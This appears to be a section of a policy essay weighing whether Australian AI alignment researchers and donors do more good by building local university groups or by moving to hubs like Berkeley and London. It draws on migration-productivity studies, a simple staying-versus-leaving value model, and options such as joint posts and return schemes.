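The whole group would cost about 8% of the safety institute's ongoing budget. If the government gave the institute $100 million a year and the institute passed on a tenth of it, the grants could fund 15 such groups, more than Australia could find leaders for. A dedicated grant round of $10 million could support four groups for five years if their universities paid the leads. A donor could fund the lead's post permanently with about $5.4 million, assuming the money earned 4% a year after inflation.

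Five years of funding is also slightly too short. Students who started in the first year would finish around the end of the fourth, and the two who replaced them would need stipends until the end of the eighth. The lead would have to win the next grant before taking on the replacements, or hope that the university would cover their last three years.

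## The case for working abroad

A donor with $3.2 million could fund a five-person alignment group at an Australian university for five years. There is a serious argument that the money would do more to make AI safe if it helped Australians train and work in Berkeley or London instead.

The argument has four premises. Alignment researchers get more done near expert colleagues and frontier models. A safety finding benefits everyone, wherever the research is done. Powerful AI may arrive too soon for a new field to grow in Australia. And a small country should concentrate on what it does unusually well, which doesn't yet include alignment. If all four are true, ambitious Australian researchers should leave, and Australia loses little when they do.

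No well-known advocate seems to have made the whole argument about Australia, but parts of it are common in career advice. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, places the work mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with some openings in Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston. It counts this as a drawback of the career but does not tell everyone to move. People on forums are blunter. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a job hunter complained that nearly every alignment job required relocation. One person replied that family could be a good reason to stay, but asked whether anyone else should miss the most consequential events in human history because of where they lived.

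### Whether moving makes researchers more productive

People who live in these hubs mostly argue from experience, and the examples here come from people for whom moving worked out. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, from an older debate about whether a community interested in AI risk should leave the Bay Area, describes how its author and a colleague, Habryka, had each worked at four related organisations, which they could do only because so many like-minded people lived nearby. Habryka also thought he would probably never have relaunched LessWrong, a forum where people discuss alignment, if he hadn't known another member socially.

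*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) studied about 2,200 people who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers between 1981 and 2000. After allowing for home country, year and Olympiad score, it found that medallists who moved to the United States produced about four times as much mathematics, weighted by citations, as those who stayed in their home countries, and those who moved to Britain produced about twice as much.

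Those figures are probably much too high for an Australian choosing between two research jobs. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the people who moved may have been more talented or motivated in ways that a teenage test score doesn't capture. They could trace only 55% of the medallists, and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. A medallist who became a banker is harder to trace than one who published 50 papers, so the "stayers" probably include many people who had given up research. If half of them had, the average stayer would look half as productive as the ones still doing mathematics. According to a 2021 summary from the IMF, where Agarwal worked, the American advantage comes partly from differences in who did research at all (the "extensive margin").

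Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, found a smaller effect among inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. After moving, they applied for 33% more patents per year than similar inventors who stayed. Even this figure could overstate the benefit of the place itself, because people tend to move when somebody offers them a better job.

The best evidence for Australia comes from foreign students in the United States whose visas require them to go home afterwards. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) used this rule to separate the effect of location from the effect of ambition. Scientists who lived outside the United States published much less if their home country was poor, but no less if it was rich.

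MacGarvie's slides compare Fulbright scholars, who face this requirement, with similar foreign graduates who could stay. The percentages below are calculated by treating the published coefficients as differences in logarithms.

| Income of home country | Gap in all publications | Gap in high-impact publications |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −39% | −41% |
| 50th percentile | −29% | −36% |
| 75th percentile | −16% | −30% |
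| 90th percentile | −5% | −27% |

None of the gaps in the bottom two rows is statistically significant. But if the estimate is right, 27% fewer high-impact papers would be a real loss, and a young field may depend on a few such papers. These scientists probably also went home to established departments in their subjects, which an alignment researcher returning to Melbourne would not have.

It isn't obvious how much colleagues matter. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities in 1933, so some departments suddenly lost excellent people and others didn't. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, and found no sign that losing even very good local colleagues made them less productive. Another version of the paper reports that professors did depend on good co-authors, who could work elsewhere,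 and that the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal for doctoral students.

The case for going abroad is stronger for students than for established academics. A student without an expert supervisor could lose a lot by staying in Australia, while a professor with good collaborators overseas might lose little. A professor's departure may also harm the students who stay behind more than it benefits the professor.

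Unlike a chemist in 1933, alignment researchers sometimes need a company's permission to study its product. Moving to Berkeley helps them get that permission only if they also join the company or an organisation that has an agreement with it.

### Who benefits from a finding

If a researcher in London publishes a good way to detect deception in language models, Australians can use it for free, so Australia gets most of the benefit of its emigrants' published work. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues similarly in *A Galt's Gulch for Talent* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that migration amplifies inventors' talent as well as relocating it.

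In Prato's data, when an inventor emigrated, collaborators who stayed at home applied for 16% more patents a year than similar inventors whose collaborators hadn't moved. If an emigrant had two equally productive collaborators at home, their combined gain would therefore be 32% of one inventor's output, almost as much as the emigrant's own gain of 33%. But if a university's only alignment academic leaves and the students follow, no collaborators will remain there to benefit.

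Australia also needs people who can use the findings. An official deciding whether a new model is safe enough for a hospital may need an answer that week from someone who understands both the hospital and the model. Australia's AI Safety Institute hires only citizens, so it can't fill a gap by recruiting foreigners. But a citizen who works at a leading laboratory abroad for five years and then comes home may be more useful to the government than one who never left.

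Another reply is that society needs researchers who don't depend on AI companies for their salaries. An academic can publish an embarrassing result about a model without asking its developer. This is a good reason for some people to avoid company jobs but a weak reason to stay in Australia, because Berkeley and London have universities and nonprofits too.

### The risks of relying on a few places

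Concentrating the field also makes it more fragile. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 covered Australians living in the United States too. Borders can also close. Agarwal and colleagues note that American student visas fell by 70% between the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, when the pandemic disrupted travel. A 2025 article in ANU Reporter cites a *Nature* survey in which more than 75% of researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving, after deep cuts to government science. Alignment groups in Berkeley rely heavily on private money, so those cuts probably hurt them less than they hurt most scientists.

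A small, close community can also struggle to persuade outsiders. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A computer vision professor in Sydney might take the subject more seriously from a colleague down the corridor than from a stranger in California. If every Australian who cares about alignment leaves, fewer Australian machine learning researchers will hear about it from a colleague.

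### If time is short

In its introduction to a 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours reported that some leading AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research that year, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. A student who starts a doctorate in Australia in 2027 will finish in about 2031. On those forecasts, AI will probably have begun automating the student's field by then.

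This premise supports moving abroad mainly for people who can already do research and could join an existing team within months. The case is much weaker for a new graduate, because a doctorate at Oxford also takes years. The premise also supports some work in Australia, since the government will need advice in 2027 whether or not local universities have had time to train anyone.

The forecast also leaves a 40% chance that automation starts later, and human researchers may remain useful for years after it starts. If everyone acts on the forecast and it proves wrong, Australia will have no more supervisors in the mid-2030s than it has now.

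### What a small country should specialise in

Merchant's August 2026 report is the most detailed recent argument that Australia should specialise. Merchant discusses what the government should build, buy and negotiate for, but gives no advice on where individual researchers should work.

Merchant argues that Australia can't become self-sufficient in AI. Only the United States and China build frontier models, and security concerns rule out Chinese ones for the uses that matter most. One proposal would spend $4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories". Merchant thinks this would produce a model behind the frontier. It would cost more than importing an American model, and would be too weak to replace one if Australia lost access. France and Canada have backed national AI companies, and Merchant says both are falling further behind.

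Merchant's alternative is "managed dependence". Australia would accept that it relies on the United States, but negotiate firm terms with the American government, AI developers and data centre companies before anyone cuts it off. In return it could offer security testing, land and energy for data centres that train American models, and processed minerals such as gallium.

Merchant wants Australia's AI Safety Institute to drop its broad mandate and concentrate on national security evaluations. Ten governments already belong to the international network of testing bodies, and several have more money than Australia. But few countries can share classified intelligence with the United States as Australia does through the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Merchant suggests that Australia bring the alliance's institutes together to test models from rival countries.

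A narrower institute would probably do less for alignment in universities. It would have less reason to support research like CSIRO's project on human oversight, and doctoral students can't easily write theses on classified tests. But Merchant's case against self-sufficiency is about building frontier models, which costs far more than studying them. The five-year university group would cost less than a thousandth of the AI factories. Merchant also says that Australia's AI talent is stronger in research than in commercialisation, and that governments can improve talent more easily than capital or compute.

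The economic idea behind specialisation is comparative advantage, which means doing the work that requires giving up the least of something else. Suppose a team in Berkeley could finish either six alignment studies a year or four studies of how to verify an AI treaty, and the same team in Australia could finish either two alignment studies or three verification studies. Australia is worse at both, but it gives up only two-thirds of an alignment study for each verification study, while Berkeley gives up one and a half. Australia should therefore work on verification and leave alignment to Berkeley.

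The textbook version of comparative advantage assumes that workers can't change countries. If the Australian team can move to Berkeley, it will finish more studies of either kind there. Comparative advantage can therefore help researchers who stay in Australia choose what to work on, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay.

Verification is one kind of work that may suit Australia. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that Australia could help check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to slow AI development, such as a limit on the compute used for training. An inspector from a country with its own frontier companies might be lenient with them or spy on their rivals. Australia has no such companies and already hosts 21 stations that monitor the ban on nuclear tests, the third most of any country. The article proposes a research programme,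 open to universities, that could test whether a data centre's electricity use reveals that it is training a model.

This would be safety research but mostly not alignment, because it would check what developers do rather than what their models have learned. It is also hard to reconcile with Merchant's plan. The Lowy Institute concedes that China wouldn't see an American ally as neutral, and China would trust Australia even less if American companies trained their frontier models there.

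### A simple model of staying and leaving

A researcher may be easier to replace in Berkeley than in Melbourne. Britain and the United States have better-established routes into safety jobs, so the gap between a good applicant and the next-best candidate is probably larger in Australia. Freeman and colleagues used this argument to encourage applications to Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body, but the same reasoning could apply to a university.

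It can be put into a simple formula for the value of working in each place:

value = personal output × share that wouldn't have happened anyway + students' later work × chance that it arrives in time

The illustrative numbers below compare an academic who could lead a group in Melbourne with a new graduate who would have no expert supervisor there. In Berkeley, the academic's output rises by a third, the same increase as for the inventors Prato studied, and the graduate's output triples. The model leaves out the students whom researchers train in Berkeley. The 40% chance comes from the forecast about automation and is pessimistic, because students' work could still matter after automation begins.

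| | Academic | Graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Output in Melbourne | 100 | 100 |
| Output in Berkeley | 133 | 300 |
| Share that wouldn't have happened anyway, Melbourne | 80% | 80% |
| Share that wouldn't have happened anyway, Berkeley | 50% | 50% |
| Later work of students trained in Melbourne | 50 | 0 |
| Chance that it arrives in time | 40% | not applicable |
| **Value in Melbourne** | **100** | **80** |
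| **Value in Berkeley** | **67** | **150** |
| Berkeley share needed to break even | 75% | 27% |

The academic should stay in Melbourne and the graduate should go to Berkeley, and the gain in output decides both cases. If Berkeley tripled the academic's output, the value of working there would rise to 150 and the academic should leave. If it raised the graduate's output by only a third, the value of working there would fall to 67 and the graduate should stay. The students matter less, because even if their work never arrived in time, the academic's value would be 80 in Melbourne and 67 in Berkeley.

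Replaceability could change the academic's answer too. 80,000 Hours says that safety jobs are hard to get because the field is short of managers. An academic who can run a team may therefore be hard to replace in Berkeley as well. If 80% of the academic's work there wouldn't have happened otherwise, Berkeley comes out ahead, 106 to 100. The person who missed out on the job might also do useful safety research somewhere else, which would raise that share further. A decision like Murfet's to leave Melbourne University could therefore have been right for the field, though bad for the university.

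The model also assumes that both people have a job in Melbourne. Most graduates who want to work on alignment have no job offer there, so they might produce almost no alignment work if they stayed. In that case, leaving would be the better choice under almost any reasonable estimates.

### Visits, joint posts and return schemes

Some people won't move, regardless of the numbers, because of a partner's job, children or ageing parents. Family can also be a reason to move to a hub. Geoffrey Irving, a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the role as a favourite job in *Reflections on AISI*, but is leaving for family reasons to return to the Bay Area and start an alignment nonprofit.

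Remote work is another option for people who stay in Australia. 80,000 Hours says it is increasingly possible at many research laboratories, and Resolution has some staff in Melbourne. The time difference is inconvenient, however. People working nine to five in Melbourne and California overlap for three hours a day during the Australian summer and one hour during the winter, four days a week, while those in Melbourne and London don't overlap at all.

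Visits could preserve much of the benefit of working abroad, if established researchers depend more on their co-authors than on colleagues nearby. Suppose the academic in the model spends a few months a year in Berkeley and gains a third of the extra output available there. Output rises to 111, and the total value, counting the students, is 109, compared with 100 for staying and 67 for leaving. This assumes the students don't suffer during the visits. No one has tested such an arrangement for alignment researchers, but Prato found that inventors kept working with people in their old country after moving, though less often.

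Some researchers, such as Rohan Hitchcock, already have joint affiliations. A post split between a nonprofit and a university would let someone supervise Australian students while working with a larger team, and the university would pay only part of the salary. There is little evidence on how well these posts work. A useful agreement would specify how many months the researcher spends in Australia and how many students they supervise.

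A branch of an overseas organisation could bring several colleagues at once. Agarwal and colleagues think new centres of talent could form outside the United States, because people move to that country partly to join others who have already moved there. They point to a mathematics institute in Brazil that attracts talent from across South America, and to New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, which some Olympiad contestants named as their dream university. They propose combining open borders, full scholarships and a top-ranked university. Australia has highly ranked universities, but it would need to fund the scholarships and find the supervisors.

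The best evidence is for return schemes. Kahn and MacGarvie found that Fulbright scholars spent more than twice as many years outside the United States after graduating as comparable scientists. Those from richer countries published about as much and were cited about as often as their peers, and they wrote substantially more articles with co-authors from their home countries. A scheme that paid for an Australian's doctorate abroad in return for some years of work at home might therefore help Australia quite a lot, with little loss to the field.

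Australia has begun to recruit overseas scientists in general. In 2025 the Australian Academy of Science launched a Global Talent Attraction Program with relocation packages, research funding and help for families, according to ANU Reporter. ANU Reporter also suggested that Australia might bring back its own emigrants. The European Commission announced a similar two-year package worth €500 million. It is unclear whether the Australian program has recruited anyone who works on alignment.

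Prato's economic model gives a reason not to overdo such incentives. It simulated a European tax cut for foreigners and returning migrants that was just large enough to end the brain drain. The tax cut raised Europe's productivity growth by 3% for the first 25 years but lowered it by 3% in the long run, because fewer Europeans were learning from people in the United States and passing on what they learned. Both effects are small, since 3% of the growth rate is only about 0.04 percentage points. Australia is a long way from having too many alignment researchers at home, and a fellowship for two or three returning group leaders would take few researchers from Berkeley. The fellowship would need to lead to continuing university posts, or the fellows would have to leave again when it ended.
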